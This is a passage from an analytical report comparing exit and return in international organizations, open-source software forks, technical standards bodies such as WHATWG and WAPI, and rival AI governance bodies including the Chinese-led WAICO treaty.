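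The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes no AI body. The OECD and the UN's AI panel and dialogue are not on it. The closest entries are the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. According to the memorandum, the president's review is continuing, so the United States could still withdraw from AI bodies.

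Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the list shows that the United States is choosing to leave bodies where it has little influence. It is staying in the World Bank, where it has the most votes, and in the UN itself, where it has a Security Council veto.

If the historical pattern holds, a later administration will rejoin some of these bodies. In *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, Cottiero (2026) expects that to be harder than before. She argues that earlier American exits were mostly tactical, while the current ones reflect hostility to international organizations in general. The State Department has also lost staff and whole offices that would help the country re-engage. The historical data end in 2022, so they can't settle the matter, and in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) von Borzyskowski and Vabulas themselves allow that future exits may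 look different.

### Informal bodies

The dataset applies to only part of AI governance. The OECD and the Council of Europe are treaty organizations with secretariats, but the AI summits and the network of government testing institutes are not. The UN's AI panel consists of individual experts, so states have no membership to give up.

When a state leaves an informal network, the other members get less warning and less time to respond than they would in a formal organization. Most formal organizations require a leaving state to wait six months to a year, and the Postal Union dispute shows how much bargaining can happen in that time. A government can leave an informal network by sending nobody to the next meeting, which breaks no treaty and may go unreported.

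A formal right to leave can also help members who stay. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they need unanimity. They argue that states at risk of being outvoted want a legal way to leave as insurance, and that having one strengthens their voice. WAICO's founding agreement contains an exit clause.

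States can also disengage without leaving, by paying their dues late or blocking appointments, as the United States has done with judges at the World Trade Organization. A count of exits leaves out these cases, and would also leave out a testing institute that stayed in its network but stopped sharing results.

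## What do open-source forks show about leaving a shared project?

Unlike a government leaving an international organization, programmers who leave an open-source project can almost take it with them, because they may copy all of its code and carry on under another name. Forks therefore show how members behave when leaving is unusually easy.

### Why an open license makes leaving cheap

An open-source license lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program's source code, the text that programmers write, for any purpose. The owner can put later versions under a stricter license but can't take back the versions already released, so unhappy developers can always start their own project from those.

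Copying a project's code takes minutes, but its name is often someone's trademark. Its lists of known bugs and years of discussion are harder to copy than the code, as Robles and González-Barahona (2012) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*. Most importantly, somebody has to keep fixing and extending the copy, so in the game described earlier, E (what a member gets by leaving) depends mostly on how many other developers would join the fork.

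Programmers long treated forks as a last resort because they split a community and duplicate its work. This norm worked much like Hirschman's loyalty, since it delayed exit and gave members more time to argue for changes. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner interviewed 18 developers for *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (2020) and found that the stigma against forking had mostly gone. They link the change to GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source projects, where copying a project is the normal first step in contributing to it.

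Even if nobody uses it, the right to fork can restrain a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in. A maintainer who ignores a major contributor risks losing that person and perhaps half the team to a rival version. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) quotes the programmer David Wheeler, who compared starting a fork to calling for a vote of no confidence in a parliament. One maintainer told Zhou and colleagues that he answers complaints promptly and tries to accept other people's changes, which makes a fork less necessary. This is thin evidence, since only four of the 18 interviewees maintained a project that others had forked. But when the threat of a fork works, there is little to observe, as in the game.

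### Two forks that changed the original

In the mid-1990s a small group working with the Free Software Foundation controlled GCC, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor (a compiler). Releases were slow, developers who sent in improvements, such as better support for Intel's Pentium chips, could wait a long time for an answer, and complaints changed little. In August 1997 a group that included engineers at Cygnus Solutions, a company selling support for free software, started a fork called EGCS, which accepted changes more readily and released them sooner.

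Many of the active developers moved to EGCS but kept assigning copyright in their work to the Foundation, which kept it legally simple to merge the fork back. In April 1999 the Foundation gave up its own version and made EGCS the official GCC, with the fork's steering committee in charge. Robles and González-Barahona attribute this to the fork's technical superiority. A later split over browser standards ended in a similar way.

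Node.js is software that runs JavaScript programs on servers. The company Joyent owned the name and controlled the project, and by 2014 the project's main contributors were complaining about slow releases and one company's control over decisions. They formed a group to press for open governance, and Joyent responded by creating an advisory board with no power to make decisions. In December, several leading contributors launched a fork called io.js, run by a technical committee they chose themselves.

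Within about two months of the fork, Joyent announced that it would hand Node.js to an independent foundation. The io.js developers voted to join the foundation in May 2015, and the two versions merged in September under rules modeled largely on the fork's. Leaving gave the developers control of the project, after complaints from inside had won them only an advisory board. Joyent had little choice, because it owned the name but could not have kept the project going for long without the developers. In the game's terms, L (the members' value to the institution) was very high.

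### One fork that won and one that failed

OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, belonged to Sun Microsystems. Outside contributors had complained for years that Sun controlled the project too tightly and was slow to accept their work. The software company Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and the contributors feared it would neglect OpenOffice. In September that year a group of them set up the Document Foundation and released a fork, LibreOffice. They invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice name. Oracle declined, and its representatives asked members of OpenOffice's community council who had joined the new foundation to step down.

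Most Linux distributions (packaged versions of the Linux operating system) soon replaced OpenOffice with LibreOffice. Oracle stopped selling a commercial version in April 2011 and gave the code to another nonprofit, the Apache Software Foundation. OpenOffice still exists, but with few developers. In 2016 the head of the project raised the possibility of closing it because the remaining volunteers were struggling to fix security flaws. The licenses made matters worse, because LibreOffice could take code from OpenOffice, but OpenOffice could not take LibreOffice's improvements without changing its own license.

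The most useful example of a failed fork is the Linux version of the C library, which provides basic functions that almost every program relies on. In the early 1990s, Linux developers found that the GNU project's library, glibc, did not serve their system well, so they forked it and maintained their own version for several years. The glibc maintainers responded by improving theirs, and after they released a much better version in 1997, Linux developers went back to it.

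Most of the glibc fork's own improvements were lost. Robles and González-Barahona report that glibc could not absorb them because nobody was sure who had written what, and the GNU project is strict about recording copyright. The fork failed as a product, but competition from it may have pushed glibc to improve, so the fork's users probably got some of what they wanted.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps its data in a computer's memory so that programs can read it quickly. Salvatore Sanfilippo created it in 2009 under the BSD license, which allows almost any use, including selling the software as a service. The company that later owned the name, now also called Redis, promised in 2018 that the core database would always keep that license. When Sanfilippo stepped back in 2020, the company set up a core team of five, including one engineer from Amazon and one from Alibaba.

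Both sides had grievances. Redis complained that Amazon, Google and other cloud providers made money from the software without contributing enough. On March 20, 2024, it moved new versions to licenses that stop competitors from offering Redis as a service on workable terms. Valkey's *Documentation* notes that the company changed the license in the code on the same day it announced the change. The two core team members from outside the company could not have voted it down, so there was hardly any time for voice.

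Eight days later the Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced a fork named Valkey, which continued from the last version under the old license. Its founders were six active contributors, one each from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent. Foster found that in the year before the license change, 12 outsiders who each made at least five changes accounted for 54 percent of all changes to Redis. The company's own regular contributors accounted for 28 percent, although their changes were much larger. In the following six months, no outsider made five or more changes. Valkey had 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 of whom had worked on Redis.

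Redis seems to have expected the fork. After announcing the license change, its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said "I wouldn't be surprised if Amazon sponsors a fork" (FOSS Force, 2024). A year later, in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) wrote that the change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own version. Threatening to leave gave Amazon and Google no leverage, because the company wanted them to stop using its software for free.

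The same post admitted that the change had hurt relations with the wider community. From May 2025 Redis again offered an open-source license, the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Sanfilippo had returned to the company in November 2024 and led the push for the AGPL, so a valued insider's voice probably mattered as well as the fork.

This was only a partial reversal. The AGPL is stricter than the old license, and Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* points out that the company still controls the project and can change the license again. The people who left have mostly stayed away. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026), from an analyst firm whose clients include Amazon and Google, found that developers had changed Valkey's code slightly more often than Redis's in all but two months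 of 2025. The data do not show which database more people use.

### How forks usually end

The famous cases are a biased guide, since people remember the forks that succeeded. To get a more systematic sample, Robles and González-Barahona searched the English Wikipedia in August 2011 and found 220 software forks with a new name, their own website and other infrastructure, and a separate group of developers. They looked up why each fork had started and whether the fork and the original were still active. Technical disagreements were the most common reason (27 percent). Another 20 percent of the forks took over a project that its owners had abandoned or seemed about to abandon, and 13 percent were started to give the community more say.

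The table gives the outcomes for the 218 forks that could be classified. The last column leaves out the 44 takeovers because the original projects had stopped, so contributors did not have the option of staying to argue.

| Outcome | All forks | Without takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continue | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork continues | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original continues | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
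| Neither continues | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| The fork merges back | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

GCC and Node.js are exceptions, because only a handful of forks ever merge back. States, by contrast, often rejoin the organizations they left. A returning state has to negotiate terms and pay its dues, while returning programmers have to combine two codebases that have diverged and may also have to resolve copyright questions.

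Zhou and colleagues studied a much larger set of less famous forks. They wrote a program to separate real forks from the millions of temporary copies on GitHub, using signs such as a year of independent work or contributions from outsiders. The program found 15,306 forks, and a manual check of 300 suggested that about 95 percent were genuine. Among the 14,254 that split from a project that was still active, the fork outlived the original in 51 percent of cases and did not in 44 percent. Both were still active in the remaining 5 percent.

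That 5 percent is far below the 55 percent in the Wikipedia sample, mostly because a project has to be fairly successful before a Wikipedia article mentions it. Neither figure gives the odds for a fork with serious backing.

More than half of the developers interviewed had copied the project to contribute to it. They began developing their copies separately after maintainers ignored them or rejected their changes, so for them exit came after voice had failed. Many did not see themselves as competing with the original, and some said they would like to merge one day, but none had concrete plans. Only about one fork in six had ever exchanged code with its parent.

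### When the owner changes the license

Forks like Valkey, in which users leave after the owner changes the terms, are recent. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved off open-source licenses since 2018 and found five lasting forks, which resulted from only three license changes. These changes affected Redis; Elasticsearch, a search engine that Amazon forked as OpenSearch; and HashiCorp's Terraform, which manages cloud infrastructure.

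Terraform users tried voice first. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore the license. HashiCorp did not, and the fork, OpenTofu, began 15 days after the license change. Successful forks had usually depended on people who already knew the code, as LibreOffice did. OpenTofu had nobody who had worked on Terraform. In its first year, 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations maintained it, and one company, Spacelift, did over half the work. Users with money can apparently replace developers from the original project, though Foster considered it too early to judge whether these forks would last.

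Contributors can avoid the problem by choosing a project whose owner can't change the terms alone. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) examined 105 data and AI software projects from 2018 to May 2026 and recorded license changes, removed features and abandoned free editions. At least one of these happened at 23 of the 61 projects controlled by a single company (38 percent) and at 2 of the 43 governed by a neutral foundation (5 percent). The sample is not random, and companies may keep the projects they most want to earn money from, which could explain part of the difference.

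In April 2025 the company Synadia tried to take NATS, a messaging system, out of the foundation that hosted it and put it under a restrictive license. The foundation's charter prevented this, and the two sides settled within weeks. Users kept the open license without having to build a fork.

### Security fixes that never arrive

The main safety problem with forking is that two teams have to fix the same flaws, because any flaw in the code at the time of the split exists in both versions. When one team publishes a fix, it also shows attackers what to look for in the other version.

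A well-run fork can keep adopting most of the original project's security fixes. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) found that Neovim, a fork of the text editor Vim, had adopted over 76 percent of Vim's security fixes. The median delay was 37 days, but more than a quarter of the fixes took over three months. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) found that some cryptocurrencies built on copies of Bitcoin's code fixed even critical flaws only tens of months after Bitcoin's developers had disclosed them. Forks that copy only some later changes can also import flaws. According to *BlockScope* (2022), Dogecoin's developers copied a flawed change from Bitcoin and did not add the missing security check.

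*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) searched nearly all public code for forks that lack fixes for known flaws. It started from 7,162 projects with such flaws and used a huge archive of software history to find forks made after a flaw appeared and before it was fixed. The latest version of about 1.7 million forks seemed to lack at least one fix. The practical risk is smaller than that number suggests, because most of these forks have no users and some developers had fixed the flaw in another way.

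They therefore narrowed the search to serious flaws in popular, active forks. Of the 195 cases they checked by hand, 135 were genuine, though two badly maintained forks supplied more than half of the 195. Thirteen maintainers' replies confirmed nine of the flaws. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel fixed theirs within days, but most of those who replied said they lacked the resources to do so.

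Fixes made in forks also often fail to reach the original project. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects. Maintainers of the originals accepted 90 percent of the contributions forks offered, but the typical fork offered only about 7 percent of its changes. The researchers then searched the forks for useful changes that related projects lacked. They checked 153 security fixes by hand and found that in 83 cases the project without the fix was probably still vulnerable. They had picked the 153 as likely problems, so the result doesn't mean that half of all projects are exposed.

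Zhu and colleagues also describe tokio-tar, a fork of a tool for unpacking archive files. It had become the most widely used version in its family before its maintainers quietly stopped working on it. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Other versions got a fix, but tokio-tar's users had to notice the problem and switch to a different fork.

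### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Much of the AI stack is ordinary software, so the comparison with open-source forks applies to it directly. In April 2026, Mem0, a tool that gives AI agents a memory, removed one way of storing data from its free edition. According to Dmitrenko, affected teams could stay on the old version, do without the feature or move to the company's hosted service. The old license also allowed a fork, but few teams would maintain a whole project to keep one feature.

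The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a license that allows almost any use. The model avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. A month later the American search company Perplexity released a modified version called R1 1776. By Perplexity's account, experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company collected some 40,000 user questions about them, wrote or gathered factual answers, and trained R1 further on these. In the company's tests the new model answered the questions, and its mathematics and reasoning scores barely changed.

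Like a fork, R1 1776 had a new name and different leadership, and Perplexity needed nobody's permission to make it. But Perplexity had less to work with than Valkey's founders, who received source code they could read and edit line by line. Perplexity received DeepSeek's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, but not the training data. It could not find the censorship in the weights and delete it, so it had to train the model to give different answers.

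Such a change can be shallower than it looks. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues found that a smaller R1 1776 model discussed the sensitive topics, but some of the refusals came back in a copy compressed to save memory.

Continuing the work is also much harder with a forked model than with forked software. About 30 programmers can keep Valkey competitive, because each improvement builds on the existing code. A developer who wants a much better model usually has to train a new one, which takes far more computing power than adjusting an old one. When DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025, Perplexity could not patch the improvement into its own version, R1 1776, and would have had to repeat its training on the new model. In August it withdrew R1 1776 from its service for software developers because the model had fallen behind.

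Developers can combine models by averaging the weights of two that started from the same base, which sometimes preserves the skills of both, or by training one model on another's answers. But averaging rarely works for models that different laboratories trained separately, and either method produces a new model that somebody has to test from scratch. Programmers porting a security fix can usually see which lines changed and why, but a laboratory that trains a dangerous behavior out of its model has no equivalent list of changes to send to the people who modified earlier copies.

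The right to fork is also a weaker threat against a model's developer. Joyent gave way because the people leaving were the ones who built Node.js. Users of an open-weight model contribute publicity, bug reports and tools, but they rarely train it, so the laboratory can carry on without them. It can also keep its next model closed. Redis's last BSD version was still a good foundation for Valkey two years later, whereas R1 1776 was out of date in about six months. A government that builds a national model on open weights can therefore keep that model, but it still depends on a foreign laboratory for a better one.

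## Why do standards bodies split, and when do they rejoin?

A technical standard is a published set of specifications that manufacturers and programmers agree to follow, usually so that their products work together. Copying a standard is about as easy as copying open-source code, but the copy has no effect until other companies build products to match it. The Linux fork of the C library was useful to Linux users on its own, whereas laptops built to a wireless standard that only their maker follows can't use it to connect to other companies' devices.

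The IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, made its 802.11a standard about five times faster than the popular 802.11b. But 802.11a used a different radio band, so it didn't work with the equipment people already owned. *WAPI* (Gao 2008), a case study of a Chinese rival to Wi-Fi, gives this incompatibility as the reason 802.11a failed. In 2003 the IEEE released a standard with the same speed on the old band.

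### The browser makers leave

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was responsible for HTML, the language of web pages. Around 2000 it began replacing HTML with XHTML, a stricter language in which small mistakes could stop a page from displaying. Browser makers were slow to follow because billions of existing pages did not meet the new rules.

At a W3C workshop in June 2004, the browser makers Opera and Mozilla proposed extending existing HTML. The participants voted this down 14 to 8, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, although the publisher O'Reilly gives 11 to 8. Ian Hickson, then at Opera, reported that every browser maker present favored something like the proposal, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. Many of these members thought that browsers were becoming obsolete.

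On June 4, 2004, people from Opera, Mozilla and Apple announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). They had been drafting by private email for several months, so they already had an alternative when they lost the vote. In its *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), the group also promised to submit the results to a standards organization, so the founders were not planning a permanent break. In an email reproduced in van Kesteren's *WHATWG, W3C, and HTML* (2011), Hickson wrote that they had begged the W3C to let them do the work there.

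In the game from the theory section, an institution gives way to members it can't do without if they can credibly threaten to leave. The W3C resisted the browser makers' arguments because most of its members underestimated how much it needed them, and only their departure changed its mind. By October 2006 no major browser supported the next version of XHTML, and Berners-Lee conceded that HTML had to change step by step. In March 2007 the W3C started a new HTML group, opened it to non-members and invited the browser makers to join (W3C, 2007).

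### How HTML became one standard again

The two groups then developed HTML5 together, but they fell out again over what a standard should be. In 2011 WHATWG stopped numbering versions of HTML and began treating it as a "living standard" that its editors update continually. The W3C went on publishing fixed, numbered versions, and for years the two official texts differed slightly. Hickson also had a pettier complaint, that WHATWG had needed more than a year to persuade the W3C even to mention the more liberal license on WHATWG's copy.

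WHATWG made the reunion possible in December 2017 by adopting several of the W3C's practices. In *WHATWG Working Mode Changes*, the W3C welcomed a patent policy that lets anyone implement the standard without paying royalties, regular fixed snapshots of the text, and a code of conduct. Under the agreement the two bodies signed in May 2019, WHATWG writes HTML, and the W3C comments on it and endorses the snapshots. The W3C abandoned its own plans for HTML 5.3.

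The agreement (W3C, 2019) is mostly non-binding. If the two sides disagree, the objection goes to WHATWG's editors, then to its steering group, and eventually to the W3C's director. If they still disagree, the W3C may publish a different version, and WHATWG may then end the agreement. Either side can also leave on nine months' notice, a delay that should encourage both to argue first. The two bodies extended the agreement to more specifications in 2021, and in August 2026 the W3C still listed WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard.

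When the W3C and WHATWG reunited, the group that had left mostly won, as also happened when the GCC fork became the official GCC. The reunion also changed who has a say in HTML. The W3C had over 400 members in 2007. When the agreement took effect, WHATWG's steering group consisted of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and WHATWG's rules reserve seats for companies that develop a major browser engine. A group that speaks for blind users, for example, can no longer vote on HTML. It can only raise issues with the editors, as anyone may, or press the W3C to withhold its endorsement.

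### China's WAPI standard

China had a reasonable complaint about Wi-Fi, whose original security method relied on a weak 40-bit key that everyone on a network shared and attackers could easily break. In 2001 the Chinese government set up a group of research institutes and companies, including Huawei and Lenovo, to write a more secure standard. The group produced WAPI, and in November 2003 regulators announced that all wireless network equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to comply with it from December 1.

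The regulators also classed WAPI's encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to 11 Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have to make their products under an agreement with one of them, and because many were their competitors, they feared that their designs would leak. The IEEE offered to build WAPI into 802.11i, the security standard it was then writing, but China kept to its plan and only postponed the deadline to June 2004.

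The companies then threatened an exit of their own. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade group, said its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China if there was no compromise by the deadline, and Intel said it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. China had little to replace these products with. According to Gao, only one Chinese company, Founder, had certified products, and its network equipment cost too much to make and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

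The US government took up the companies' case, and in April 2004 China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI and take part in the international bodies on wireless security, according to the American trade office's summary of the talks (USTR 2004). Gao adds that the United States promised in return to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization. China therefore had other reasons to give way besides the lack of compatible products.

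China now tried voice by asking ISO and the IEC to adopt WAPI as an international standard. The process was not entirely fair. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to attend a meeting in Florida in November 2004. The organizers of the next meeting, in Frankfurt, took WAPI off the agenda, and the Chinese delegation walked out.

In the ballot that ended in March 2006, eight of the 30 national bodies that voted on China's WAPI supported it, while 24 of 31 supported the IEEE's 802.11i. Some members objected that WAPI's designers had kept parts of it secret, so outsiders could not rule out a back door. They also worried that it was incompatible with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi standards, and by the IEEE's count more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i. China accused the IEEE of intimidation, and some other members noticed the IEEE's intense lobbying.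 But given the margin, a fairer process would probably have produced the same result.

WAPI survived in China, where the government told its own offices to favor Chinese wireless technology and regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Apple at first sold iPhones there with the Wi-Fi removed, but by 2010 it had a model that supported both, the technology magazine CIO reported. A second Chinese proposal won a majority in an ISO vote in January 2010. Even so, the Linux kernel documentation reports little evidence of WAPI use outside China. Manufacturers added WAPI to reach China's large market but did not give up the existing standard.

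The browser makers left together, and their HTML worked with existing pages, whereas China left alone with a standard that did not work with existing equipment and promised within five months to return. These cases support the prediction that when an institution's value depends on how many others use it, members rarely leave alone, and those that do often return.

### International and European AI standards

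Americans and Chinese still work together on SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI. The American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. This management standard describes how an organization should assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. Auditors can certify that a company follows it.

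The EU is writing its own AI standards because they have a legal role under its AI Act. A company that follows a harmonized standard, one that the European Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the Act's matching requirements. The standards are written by JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Chinese and American bodies have no vote there, although foreign companies can send experts through their European subsidiaries.

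JTC 21 can adopt international standards and has adopted some basic ones, such as those on AI terminology. But ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about risks to the organization that uses it, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality, attributes JTC 21's delays partly to such gaps in the international standards, along with a tight timetable and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large and varied committee.

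In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC said they would miss the August deadline for the standards (Euronews, 2025). In October their boards asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the end of 2026 as the new target. In October 2026, the Commission listed the first harmonized standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*).

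The EU had to postpone part of its AI Act. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others from August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

Speeding up its work has caused quarrels inside the committee. Smith describes heated debates among its hundreds of experts over working methods and who may participate. One outside complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerned the committee's transparency and mix of experts. On November 27, the Ombudsman's office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to act. So even the European members are using voice against a body that Europe set up for its own purposes.

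### Standards for AI agents

An AI agent that books a flight has to connect to the airline's system. A protocol is a standard for how the two programs exchange messages. The most widely used protocol for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. Because Anthropic controlled it, Anthropic's rivals had the same reason to worry as Amazon did about Redis.

Anthropic dealt with this by giving the protocol away. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP along with projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026. Its eight founding members at the highest level, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are all American. But anyone may implement MCP, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have supported it since 2025.

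The American government is trying to influence agent standards without writing them itself. In February 2026 the standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which brings companies together, collects public comments and funds research on agents' security and identity. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) summarizes the plan, in which industry leads the drafting and the United States seeks leadership in the international standards bodies. The government is therefore staying in those bodies and hoping to dominate them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim.

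### China's two tracks

China writes its own AI standards and takes part in international ones. In July 2024 its industry ministry and three other agencies published a plan that called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. Since September 2025 a mandatory national standard has specified how online services must label AI-generated text, images and sound.

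This is partial exit, and China seems to have learned from WAPI. A labeling rule does not stop a foreign product from working with other products, so manufacturers have less reason to boycott the rule. China may also find users for its standards abroad through WAICO, the Shanghai-based organization it founded in July. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardization, leaves open whether WAICO's 37 members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

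### Which AI standards are splitting

Safety and management standards are splitting, but protocols so far are not. A company that abandoned MCP would have to persuade airlines and banks to build a second connection, and its own customers would suffer until they did. When the EU writes a separate quality management standard, European AI systems still work with everyone else's. Companies that sell in several markets bear most of the extra cost because they have to satisfy several sets of auditors. The EU itself mainly loses experts' time and faces delays, including a substantial postponement of 16 months.

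The split in safety standards is still incomplete. The EU, China and the United States all take part in the ISO/IEC work, and a later international standard could absorb much of the European one. But there is little pressure to do this quickly, because a difference between two management standards mostly inconveniences compliance departments, whereas HTML's two versions inconvenienced web developers everywhere. The difference also makes safety tests harder to compare across countries, but customers don't notice this the way they would notice a product that doesn't work.

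Disputes over security could still split the agent protocols, as one nearly split Wi-Fi. WAPI was a security standard built into a protocol, so a dispute about safety became one about compatibility. Agents may be heading for the same problem. Techzine calls MCP far from secure and notes that new protocols are often insecure because developers dislike the extra work of adding safeguards. A government that lost patience could require agents in its country to prove their identity by a national method. Companies would probably do what Apple did and support both the national and the international method, which costs much less in software than in chips. The national method could then last for years, even if nobody abroad wanted it.

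## Why were rival AI governance organizations founded, and why do some states join both?

AI diplomacy has partly split since 2023. The United States and China each lead their own group, but they still meet in the older forums, and one country, Kazakhstan, has signed up with both groups. A government can belong to both by paying a second set of dues and committing some diplomats' time, much as Apple could sell a phone that supported both Wi-Fi and China's WAPI standard. In August 2026, American officials drafted a letter meant to stop countries from belonging to both.

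### From one summit to two camps

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. That consensus weakened at the Paris summit in February 2025, where about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, and he warned governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. Neither country lost anything by refusing, and both kept attending the summits.

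In Shanghai on July 26, 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang made the first proposal for a separate organization, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that told agencies to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In August, the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, but Magliveras points out that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

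In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains. The first signatories besides the United States were Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

In February 2026 the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and lost. Later that month it joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the voluntary declaration of the New Delhi summit, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. India, the host, joined Pax Silica that week. The American positions would be consistent if Washington objected to a standing UN panel because it might gain authority over time, but accepted a voluntary declaration because it binds nobody and has no staff.

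On July 16, 2026, ministers and other representatives of 29 states signed the agreement founding WAICO, the Chinese-led organization, in Shanghai. Another eight states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The month before the Shanghai signing, 35 governments had signed a looser American document, the AI Opportunity Statement.

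### What the WAICO treaty provides

Any state may join WAICO. The treaty lists no membership criteria, and the organization's Council approves applications. Like the UN's AI bodies, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, joint research, support for open-source AI, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and coordinating members' rules and technical standards.

The treaty creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, which makes decisions and elects a chairperson, and the Secretariat carries the decisions out. According to SESEC, the Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

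The Council can meet if two-thirds of all members are present. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. With the 29 original signatories as members, a quorum would be 20. If all 20 voted, two-thirds would be 13.3, so a decision would need 14 votes, though Magliveras rounds down to 13.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
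|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

A minority of members can therefore make decisions when attendance is poor. Even fewer votes could be needed if the Council follows the UN practice of counting abstaining states as not voting. If 20 members attended and five abstained, ten votes would be enough.

The row for three members matters because the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. A decision would then take two votes, since two-thirds of two is 1.3, rather than the single vote Magliveras worries could be enough. He is still right about the danger, because two governments could adopt the rules of procedure and the budget before most signatories had joined.

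WAICO's founding agreement has not yet taken effect. China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify. The treaty still needed two more ratifications. The countries usually called members are, strictly, signatories that are still free to back out.

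Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus an extra one for the poorest. WAICO may also accept money from governments, companies, international organizations and individuals, and may earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's aims. China, the host, is the most likely source of extra money, so this protection depends on the Council's willingness to turn China down.

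A member can leave with at least a year's written notice but must still pay any dues it owes. Daßler and colleagues would expect this kind of exit right as insurance where a state can be outvoted.

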